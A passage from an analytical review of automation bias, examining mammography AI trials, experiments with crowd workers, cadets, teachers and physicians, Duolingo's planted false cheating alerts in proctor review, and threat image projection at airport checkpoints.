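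The gap looks larger among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software. They caught 83.3 percent of cancers with it and 89.6 percent without it (odds ratio 0.53, 0.29 to 0.97). Watanabe, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, cite that odds ratio as a sign of harm, but it came from one subgroup, and the researchers who calculated it urged caution.

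The comparison is observational because nobody assigned women or radiologists at random to use the software. Of the mammograms read with it, 73 percent came from women screened about a year earlier, compared with 58 percent of those read without it. Radiologists caught a smaller share of cancers in women who had been screened recently, perhaps because the cancers had less time to grow, so this difference alone could make the software look worse. The researchers adjusted for the time between screenings, but they could not rule out other differences, such as radiologists using the software more often on difficult cases.

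Even if the software did reduce detection, the cause may have been that radiologists relied on it too little rather than too much. By one optimistic estimate, it would help them find one additional cancer in every 1,000 women, while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who has dismissed thousands of false marks could easily dismiss a correct one. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know whether the software had marked the missed cancers. If it had, that would suggest radiologists disregarded the software, whereas missing an unmarked cancer would be an omission error if the radiologist would have found it unaided.

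The design of laboratory experiments may also have hidden such errors. In a study funded by a software company, Watanabe and colleagues tested a newer AI on 90 cancers that radiologists had originally missed and 32 healthy cases. Seven radiologists read each mammogram without help and then immediately looked at the AI's marks. Their detection rate rose from 51 to 62 percent. Because they had already finished their own search, they had little opportunity to rely on the AI and search less carefully. In routine use, a radiologist may expect the AI's help from the start.

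### Screening with current AI

Current AI has done much better in large screening programmes. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI sorted mammograms into those to be read by one radiologist and those to be read by two, and marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* described it in early 2026 as the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results.

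The final paper, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, measured how many women were later diagnosed with a cancer that screening had not caught. The rate was no worse with AI, and ecancer reports that it was 12 percent lower. Diagnostic Imaging reports that screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

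The German PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women with AI support. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, so the study was not a randomised trial, and they used it more often on mammograms that the AI classified as normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's assessment and for which radiologists read the case.

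Good results like these do not reveal the size of automation bias, because they combine the benefit of correct outputs with the harm of wrong ones. Let $w$ be the share of cancers that the AI misses, $G$ the percentage-point gain in detection on the cancers it flags, and $B$ the automation bias on those it misses. The net change in detection is

$$\Delta = (1-w)G - wB$$

In MASAI, $\Delta$ was 6.7 points. Suppose the AI missed a quarter of the cancers and the change in the number of readers had no effect of its own. A gain of 10 points on flagged cancers would then imply a bias of about 3 points, and a gain of 15 would imply a bias of about 18. Both cases give the same trial result, but in the second, the AI causes radiologists to miss many more of the cancers it does not flag.

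The Swedish laboratory experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues shows how much a net figure can hide. With AI, the share of correct decisions rose from 74 to 80 percent because the radiologists recalled far fewer healthy women. But they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without AI and caught 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23 out of 379, or 6 points. The AI alone missed 118 cancers. If all 39 losses were among those 118 and all 16 gains were among the cancers the AI flagged, automation bias would be 33 points on the cancers the AI missed. The real figure could be much lower, since radiologists change some decisions on any second reading.

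PRAIM has more detailed data on omission errors in live work. The AI tagged mammograms it rated clearly normal, and radiologists saw the tags only if they used the AI viewer. If a radiologist using the viewer judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the women in those 1,077 cases turned out to have cancer.

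The normal tags may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where neither radiologist saw the tags, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The ratio of the two rates is 0.55 (95 percent interval, about 0.31 to 1.00). At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers, 16 more than they did. Even if the tags caused all 16 misses, the 204 cancers found after alerts could easily outweigh them in the overall result, although a second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 anyway.

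Reading times are consistent with the tags making radiologists less careful. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. But Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group, and clearly normal mammograms may be quicker to read with or without a tag. Radiologists may also have chosen the AI viewer for mammograms less likely to contain cancer, which would explain some or all of the missing 16. Hiding the tags on a random share of mammograms and following the women for later cancers would show how much of the difference the tags caused.

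## Experiments with crowd workers, cadets, teachers and physicians

The radiologists in the studies above did a version of their own job, but many experiments on AI advice recruit crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and give them decisions they would never face at work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that this helps explain why some experiments find automation bias and others don't. They reviewed studies of AI systems, many of which explain their recommendations, and nine studies found automation bias while four did not.

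| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers on a task they had no stake in | 5 | 0 |
| Experts on a task outside their own work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts on a task that matched their work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

The middle column adds up to 10, although the survey gives a total of nine. In the first row, crowd workers made judgments such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In the second row, participants such as medical students labelled articles by topic.

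The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on very few studies. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested the experts the system was meant for. If the four negative results had fallen at random among the 14 studies in the table, there would still be a 7 percent chance of finding all four in the last row or all four outside it. This count also ignores study size, and a small study of busy clinicians can easily miss a real effect.

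The type of task also differed. Most studies that found automation bias asked people to predict something, which is harder than judging something they can check. Ziadeh and Knoche think this difficulty also increases reliance on AI, but they give most weight to motivation, arguing that crowd workers have little reason to review recommendations properly.

### Pay, effort and knowledge

If automation bias comes from low motivation, paying crowd workers for accuracy should reduce it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people in the United States. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each shown with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, imitating errors that language models had made on similar material.

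They varied three things at random and measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
| Whether people who rejected a figure had to type in the right one | People who had to type accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones |
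| Whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus of £0.75 | No meaningful difference |

The result for pay is weak evidence against the motivation argument. The bonus was large compared with the basic payment of £1.95, but workers had a one in ten chance of winning it, so the average worker could expect only 7.5 pence. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Professionals whose mistakes could harm a patient or cost a client money also have very different incentives.

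The researchers' other explanation is that participants were already trying hard and could not do better. The kinds of error participants caught support this. They caught 82 percent of errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77 percent of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors where the figure broke a rule about what counts as a valid emissions value, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Each of these rates comes from very few tables, but the 51-point gap between the highest and lowest is far larger than any effect the researchers produced by changing pay or effort. Experts may therefore do better than crowd workers because they can recognise the error, whether or not they care more about finding it.

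Having to type in a correction made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong suggestions, which is a shift of criterion. It did not reduce their overall accuracy, which was 68 percent when they had to type and 66 percent when they did not, and a regression that adjusted for their characteristics found no difference. Four in seven suggestions were wrong, so the result is a poor guide to the harm in live work. But a review tool can easily reproduce the mechanism by accident if it requires a written reason for every override and none for an acceptance, because this adds the same kind of effort only to overriding.

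Crowd workers here were no more careful when the first three suggestions were wrong, so the run of correct advice at the start of the radiology experiments may have mattered less than it seems. However, the workers had to notice the errors themselves, and three cases may be too few to build or destroy trust.

A week before the experiment, 1,230 of the participants had completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so something else about sceptical people may explain the difference.

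Their advantage in accuracy may also depend on how often the AI was wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 70 percent of wrong suggestions and 30 percent of right ones, while a more trusting worker rejects 60 and 20 percent. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 70 percent of the time and the trusting worker 69 percent. If only 5 percent are wrong, the sceptic is still right 70 percent of the time, but the trusting worker is right 79 percent. An organisation that recruited sceptics because of this experiment could therefore catch more of the AI's errors but make more mistakes overall.

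Beck and colleagues list the lack of a group working without AI suggestions as a limitation. People accepted 69 percent of the suggested figures that broke a rule, but many might have picked the same wrong figure from the table without the AI.

### Skill and training

*What is Human in Judgment?* gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public without military training. The members of the public came from nine countries, were no older than 25 and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong.

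The researchers counted automation bias when a person switched from their first answer, which served as the baseline, to the AI's wrong answer. They used only the easier trials, in which the picture contained enough information to check the advice. In a logit model, which predicts the logarithm of the odds, the coefficient for being a cadet was −0.937 (standard error 0.371). This means the odds that a cadet followed wrong advice were 0.39 times those for a member of the public (95 percent interval, 0.19 to 0.81).

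The model puts the public's probability of following wrong advice at 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). Applying the coefficient to those odds gives the probability for cadets:

$$\frac{0.182}{0.818} \times e^{-0.937} \approx 0.087, \qquad \frac{0.087}{1 + 0.087} \approx 0.080$$

The researchers' own estimate for cadets is 8.3 percent (4.4 to 12.1), slightly above the result of this shortcut. The groups differ by about 10 percentage points. A linear version of the model gives 10.5 points, with an interval from about 3 to 18.

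The paper also reports rates of 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for the public. These are lower because they count the same errors as a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The higher rates also include trials in which people's first answer was wrong, so they had no right answer to abandon. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, cadets abandoned a right answer in about 11 percent of the cases where they could have done so, and the public in about 35 percent.

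Cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were better at recognising the aircraft, rather than because of what they had learned about AI or military decisions. A practice score of 52 percent is close to guessing when there are only two possible answers, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, which made little difference, but five practice rounds measure skill too roughly to rule this explanation out. Timing may also have contributed to the gap, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after language models had become far more familiar.

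Cadets were more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than people, which seems to fit the emissions experiment. In the logit model, however, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way, and whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. The description was no guide to accuracy in this experiment, because advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others.

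The figures for the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, should be read more cautiously. The researchers counted 718 such rejections among the public's 1,592 trials. Only about half of those trials can have included correct advice, which implies a rejection rate of around 90 percent. The rate is probably this high because the count includes trials in which the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to change. If so, the data do not show that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias.

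### Professionals doing their own work

Unlike the West Point cadets, who were students identifying aircraft from pictures, the 1,339 participants in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) were working teachers in Greece, and their task was marking, a regular part of their job. Each teacher saw one exercise in a suitable subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told a random half that a colleague had given the mark and the rest that an AI had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for the others, which made it too lenient.

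When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' final marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had made it and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. The supposed source made no statistically significant difference when the suggestion was too lenient.

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 22 percent, based on a regression estimate of 0.302 points. The simple difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or 14 percent. Random assignment should normally make the two estimates similar. Because they differ, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

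Both estimates are small compared with the original 3-point error. Teachers who thought a colleague had made the mistake still ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark, even with a list of the right answers in front of them. The AI label added only 0.2 to 0.3 points. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the 1.39 points came from the suggestion rather than from teachers' own views of what the work deserved. Seeing the wrong mark could have an effect several times larger than that of the label.

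In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou offers an explanation for the difference between harsh and lenient errors: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers' ratings do not fully fit this explanation, because after marking they rated the AI less favourably than the human colleague in both situations, including the one where they had deferred to it more.

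The teachers most likely to leave a harsh AI mark in place were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology. But cadets, who knew more about AI than the public, followed wrong advice less often than the public did. Familiarity with AI is therefore an unreliable basis for choosing reviewers, although neither study assigned familiarity at random.

Physicians have also followed wrong advice after training intended to prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted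 serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Both groups received sound advice on three cases, so these averages probably understate the fall on the other three. If the groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, physicians who received wrong advice on the other three named the correct diagnosis about 62 percent of the time, 29 points below the control group. Using the advice was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the whole fall came from participants who consulted it, the fall among them was about 41 points.

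As in the Cologne mammography experiment, however, the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice. Automation bias accounts for about 13 of the 29 points if these physicians would have diagnosed 75 percent of the affected cases correctly on their own, but for none if they would have diagnosed only 62 percent correctly. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped, but even after 20 hours of training, physicians' accuracy depended heavily on whether the advice was right.

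*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light indicating whether to doubt each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (1.4 to 13.9). The traffic lights gave them a second opinion as well as a reason to be careful, so the gain does not show that physicians were careless without them.

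The best evidence that expertise protects people from wrong AI advice comes from an experiment in which laypeople and primary care clinicians diagnosed skin disease with and without AI. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians, while the laypeople trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that such explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong answer.

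This tests expertise more directly than the survey's count of studies, because both groups did the same task. The result also agrees with the aneurysm experiment, in which only inexperienced radiologists showed a clear effect. The teacher and physician trials don't contradict it, since neither included novices, who might have done worse. But those trials are evidence against the stronger claim that professionals doing familiar work will reliably correct a machine.

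The two results for physicians may be compatible, since the fall in the Pakistani trial may have occurred partly or wholly because physicians lost useful help. The tasks also differed. A clinician can check a suggested skin diagnosis against the picture, while a wrong diagnosis for a written case may fit most of the facts, so the physician has to notice the one that doesn't fit. Expertise helps people catch a machine's errors only if it covers the particular errors the machine makes. Among the crowd workers, detection varied widely from one kind of error to another, even within a single task.

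## False cheating alerts planted in a live exam review queue

Duolingo, a language-learning company, measured automation bias in a working review queue by sending false cheating alerts to the people who review its English exam, without telling them. In the experiments above, even those with professionals, researchers chose the cases and nobody was waiting for the decision.

People take the Duolingo English Test at home, and the results influence university admissions and visa decisions. After each test, a human proctor watches the recording, checks any AI alerts and decides whether the person broke the rules. One alert is for copy-typing, or typing out existing text instead of composing an answer. A model detects it from keystroke timing, such as how long the person holds each key and pauses between keys. The model flags about 1 percent of people who are not copy-typing.

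Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, describe two rounds of the experiment. For each round, they picked 170 past sessions at random from those in which the model had raised no copy-typing alert, proctors had found no misconduct and nobody had referred the case for a second review. They attached a fake copy-typing alert to each session and mixed the sessions into proctors' normal work. Ortmann Lee (2026) says in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, a talk about the experiment, that each alert pointed to a specific moment in the recording. The test takers already had their certified scores, so a wrong decision could not hurt them.

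| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 January to 13 February 2025 | 15 to 31 July 2025 |
| Guidelines for proctors | Original | Revised on 28 March |
| Fake alerts rejected | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts rejected | 9% | 13% |

The genuine alerts are ones the model raised in ordinary sessions before and after the guidelines changed.

### The unaided baseline

Proctors wrongly accepted half of the fake alerts in the first round. They had already passed every one of these sessions with no copy-typing alert on the screen, so the unaided baseline, the rate at which they would wrongly flag the sessions without an alert, is close to zero. Automation bias was therefore about 50 percentage points under the original guidelines and 29 under the revised ones.

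The baseline is unlikely to be exactly zero, because a second proctor might have flagged a few sessions that the first had passed. Duolingo writes on its blog that proctors' decisions vary about as much as emergency nurses' judgements of how ill a patient is. If second proctors would have flagged 4 percent of the sessions without an alert, the bias in the first round would be 46 points instead of 50. Sending some of the same sessions through the queue again without an alert would have measured the baseline.

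Ortmann Lee reports that the proctors consistently score above 90 percent on Duolingo's accuracy checks, so they were not generally poor at their job. They could score that high and still often get false alerts wrong if false alerts are rare in those checks. For example, if one case in ten has a false alert, a proctor who gets half of those cases and 95 percent of the others right would score 90.5 percent overall.

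The original guidelines may also have contributed to the errors. They told proctors to look for irregular typing, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. The alert was also about typing, so a proctor could count similar evidence twice, once from the model and once from the video. Honest people also look away from the screen while they think. A proctor who saw someone glance away and accepted the alert may have been following the guidelines rather than deferring to the model. Clearer rules might prevent such errors more easily than training people to distrust AI.

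### The effect of the new guidelines

The revised guidelines removed irregular typing from the list and added the presence of an external resource. They also instructed proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour.

Belzak and colleagues estimated the change with a mixed-effects logistic model, which allows for some proctors being stricter than others:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{proctor } j \text{ rejects alert } i)}{P(\text{proctor } j \text{ accepts alert } i)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_i + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

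Here $X_i$ is 0 under the original guidelines and 1 under the revised ones, and $u_j$ is proctor $j$'s own tendency to reject alerts. Without $u_j$, the model would treat decisions by one unusually strict proctor as if they came from different people, which would usually make the result look more certain than it is.

The first round's rejection rate of 50 percent means even odds, so $\beta_0$ is about zero. The estimate for $\beta_1$ is 0.880 (p = 0.001), which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.880}$, or 2.41, and so raises the probability of rejection from 50 to 71 percent. The p-value implies a 95 percent interval for $\beta_1$ of roughly 0.36 to 1.40. Starting from 50 percent, that gives a second rejection rate between about 59 and 80 percent.

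These percentages are for a proctor with average strictness, for whom $u_j$ is zero. The average over all proctors is slightly closer to 50 percent if their strictness varies a lot. If $\tau$ were 1, the second figure would be about 68 percent rather than 71. A deployer should use the average over all proctors to estimate the total number of errors.

The bigger problem is that some of the improvement might have happened without the new guidelines. The two rounds were five months apart, nobody assigned proctors to the guidelines at random, and the exam's visual design changed in between. Duolingo also says on its blog that it retrains proctors whose decisions stand out, and that agreement among proctors had been rising over time.

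The second round also had 11 fewer sessions from Chinese test takers, whose fake alerts proctors had rarely rejected in the first round. At first-round rates, replacing those sessions with ones from other test takers would raise the overall rejection rate by only about 2.5 points, so the change in test takers explains little of the 21-point rise. Giving the new guidelines to only half of the proctors during the same two weeks would have resolved all of these doubts.

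### Differences by nationality

Belzak and colleagues compared the three largest nationality groups, which made up 68 of the 170 sessions in the first round and 66 in the second. "Western" means American, Canadian or French. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes, and the intervals use Newcombe's method, as in the aneurysm experiment.

| Test takers | Fake alerts rejected, first round | Fake alerts rejected, second round | Change, in points (95% interval) |
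|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 17 of 25 (68%) | 26 of 30 (87%) | 19 (−3 to 40) |
| Chinese | 5 of 28 (18%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 53 (23 to 72) |
| Indian | 6 of 15 (40%) | 11 of 19 (58%) | 18 (−15 to 46) |

The first-round bias of about 50 points was therefore an average over very different groups. It was around 32 points for Western test takers and 82 for Chinese ones. The groups are small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

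The evidence about Indian test takers is harder to interpret. The gap between them and Western test takers was 28 points in the first round (p = 0.088) and 29 points in the second (p = 0.029). Only the second gap was statistically significant, but the two were almost the same size, so there is no sign that the new guidelines narrowed or widened it. The paper's discussion also describes the rise for Western test takers as significant, although its test gives p = 0.104.

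Proctors may be more suspicious of people from other countries. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) found that proctors were more likely to identify rule violations among test takers whose nationality differed from their own. About 70 percent of Duolingo's proctors are from the Americas or Europe and 13 percent are from Asia. The paper also suggested that decisions based on AI signals might be less prone to this bias, but the first round of fake alerts offers little support for that idea.

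The old typing criterion is another possible cause. People who usually write in another script may type English unevenly without copying anything. If so, removing irregular typing from the guidelines would have helped Chinese test takers the most, and their rejection rate did rise the most. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the interval around the rise is almost 50 points wide.

### Distinguishing true alerts from false ones

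Whether the new guidelines improved decisions also depends on what happened to true alerts. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight for this kind of problem.

Suppose every genuine alert was correct. The share of wrong alerts that proctors rejected, $H$, then rose from 0.50 to 0.71, and the share of right alerts they rejected, $FA$, rose from 0.09 to 0.13. The earlier formulas give

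$$d'_{\text{before}} = 0 - (-1.34) = 1.34, \qquad d'_{\text{after}} = 0.55 - (-1.13) = 1.68$$

$$c_{\text{before}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 1.34) = 0.67, \qquad c_{\text{after}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.55 - 1.13) = 0.29$$

Under Berger and colleagues' sign convention, the criterion instead moves from −0.67 to −0.29. Under either convention, proctors became less ready to accept alerts and better at distinguishing true alerts from false ones. If only the criterion had moved, proctors who rejected 71 percent of the fake alerts would also have rejected about 22 percent of the genuine ones, but they rejected 13 percent. The 0.34 rise in sensitivity is uncertain, with an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.61 from sampling error in the fake alerts alone.

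These figures assume that every genuine alert is correct, which can't be quite right. The model flags about 1 percent of honest people, so some genuine alerts must be false. If none were, the live queue would contain no false copy-typing alarms, and the new guidelines could only have let more cheats through.

Let $f$ be the share of genuine alerts that are false, $r_F$ the rate at which proctors reject those, and $r_T$ the rate at which they reject true ones. The observed rejection rate is then

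$$r = f\,r_F + (1-f)\,r_T$$

Nobody has measured $f$. The table uses three possible values and assumes that proctors reject real false alarms as often as planted ones. After the guidelines changed, proctors rejected 40 more of every 1,000 genuine alerts, and the last column divides these extra rejections.

| Share of genuine alerts that are false | True alerts rejected, before and after | Sensitivity, before and after | Extra rejections per 1,000 alerts |
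|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0%, 13.0% | 1.34, 1.68 | 40 true alerts |
| 10% | 4.4%, 6.6% | 1.70, 2.06 | 21 false alerts, 19 true alerts |
| 18% | 0%, 0.3% | Too high to estimate | 38 false alerts, 2 true alerts |

If the share of false alarms is 18 percent, better rejection of them explains almost the whole rise from 9 to 13 percent, and the new guidelines cause almost no extra missed cheating. If the share is zero, the guidelines have no benefit in live work. The share could also be above 18 percent if proctors reject real false alarms less often than planted ones.

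A rejected alert also doesn't always mean that the proctor thinks the model was wrong. Ortmann Lee reports that when Duolingo's headphone detector flagged a hearing aid, reviewers used to reject the alert to avoid penalising the test taker, even though the model had correctly detected something in the person's ear. Asking separately whether the detection was correct and whether the person broke a rule avoids this confusion.

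Belzak and colleagues suggest using simulated or confirmed cases of misconduct to establish the correct review decisions. Duolingo could pay people to copy-type during a practice exam, then plant the sessions the model flagged in the live review queue. The share of those alerts that proctors rejected would directly estimate $r_T$.

### Planted errors and real ones

Out of 10,000 honest test takers, the model would flag about 100. If proctors treated those alerts like the fake ones, they would wrongly uphold 50 under the original guidelines and 29 under the revised ones. Some of these people might still keep their scores, because Duolingo has more than one proctor decide about the same test taker. The calculation also depends on fake alerts being as hard to reject as real false alarms, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

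The model assigned the sessions in the experiment a very low probability of copy-typing. Their scores averaged −6.20 in the first round and −6.36 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, on a log-odds scale where −6.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.2 percent. If honest people's scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags the top 1 percent lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Unlike a real false alarm, which comes from typing that resembles copying, the typical fake alert was therefore attached to typing that looked nothing like it.

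Proctors base their decision on the video rather than the model's score, so the difference may matter less than it seems from those numbers. But someone whose typing resembles copying may also look more suspicious on video. The researchers also left out borderline sessions that proctors had referred for a second review. Both choices probably made the fake alerts easier to reject, in which case the bias on real false alarms is larger than 50 and 29 points.

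Software researchers have often found planted errors easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 AI models review code for 42 computer hardware designs, each in one version with a planted bug and another with a real one. The models missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones. The planted bugs typically changed one visible symbol, whereas the real ones came from language models and were in plausible-looking code. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) also found that automated testing tools discovered artificial bugs faster than naturally occurring ones.

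The gap was larger for a system that decides whether to withhold a language model's answer to a database question. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), the system's simplest checks stopped every planted error of the kind they were designed for, and checks that used a language model as a judge stopped 70 to 90 percent. But the system withheld only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers the model produced on its own. The rates for planted errors also overstate how well the checks work, because the system was already withholding at least a third of the same answers before anyone added an error.

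All three comparisons tested software rather than human reviewers, and planted errors aren't always easier for people to spot. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT. People found these harder to spot than natural bugs from an existing collection. However, people had already caught every natural bug in that collection, so the hardest ones were missing. A deployer could make the same mistake by testing reviewers only on machine errors that earlier reviewers had noticed.

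Duolingo could make its fake alerts more realistic by attaching them to the unflagged sessions with the highest model scores. Those sessions would be closer to real false alarms, but more of them might involve undetected cheating, so the right answer would be less certain. Using supervised volunteers would remove that uncertainty but cost much more, because at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it would take about 17,000 honest sessions to produce 170 real false alarms.

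A planted case must also look like ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that forensic analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that laboratories in a 1977 American study made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on announced ones. Their laboratory in Houston disguised its tests with invented suspects, police packaging and requests in the names of real officers, but analysts still recognised 51 of the 973 samples it submitted between 2015 and 2018.

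Belzak and colleagues used different sessions in each round so that proctors would not recognise them, but they report no check on whether any proctors suspected that some alerts were fake. If proctors had recognised and rejected fake alerts at the Houston rate, they would have done so for about nine of the 170 in the first round. Excluding those nine would lower the rejection rate from 50 to 47 percent.

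## Planted weapon images at airport checkpoints

Airports have planted test cases in live work for more than 20 years, on a far larger scale than Duolingo. They use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's real bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags. The software records a hit if the security officer watching the screen (the screener) presses the alarm button in time, and a miss otherwise. Either way, the screener immediately sees a message that the weapon was a projection. A message also appears if the screener raises an alarm when there was no projection, and staff then examine the bag further.

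The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined whether the scores justify these uses, analysing 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 screeners over four years at one European airport.

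### Reliability for one screener

A screener's hit rate depends partly on luck, because one person may get a large gun in a nearly empty tray and another a knife hidden behind a laptop. Buser and colleagues treat each observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from true differences:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

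Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors. Reliability is 1 when luck has no effect on the scores and 0 when the scores are pure luck.

Nobody can observe a true score, so the researchers used split-half estimation. They paired each screener's consecutive projections, drew some of the pairs at random and put one projection from each pair in each half. They calculated each screener's hit rate in both halves and correlated the two sets of rates. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

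The correlation gives the reliability of a score based on only one half. The Spearman-Brown formula converts it to other lengths. If a test has reliability $r_1$, a test $k$ times as long has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

For example, if 125 projections give a reliability of 0.7, 250 give $1.4/1.7$, or 0.82. The formula closely matched the reliabilities that Buser and colleagues measured for up to 100 projections, so they used it to calculate how many each screener would need. The table shows the share of screeners who had too few in brackets.

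| Half-year period | Needed for 0.7 | Needed for 0.8 | Needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 (16%) | 159 (25%) | 357 (52%) |
| Last | 189 (53%) | 324 (82%) | 728 (100%) |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

The paper's main recommendation, about 100 projections for a reliability of 0.7, comes from the first five periods, when the average hit rate was below 90 percent. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 good enough for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. Screeners saw an average of 345 projections in half a year, which is enough for 0.8 in an average period but not for 0.9.

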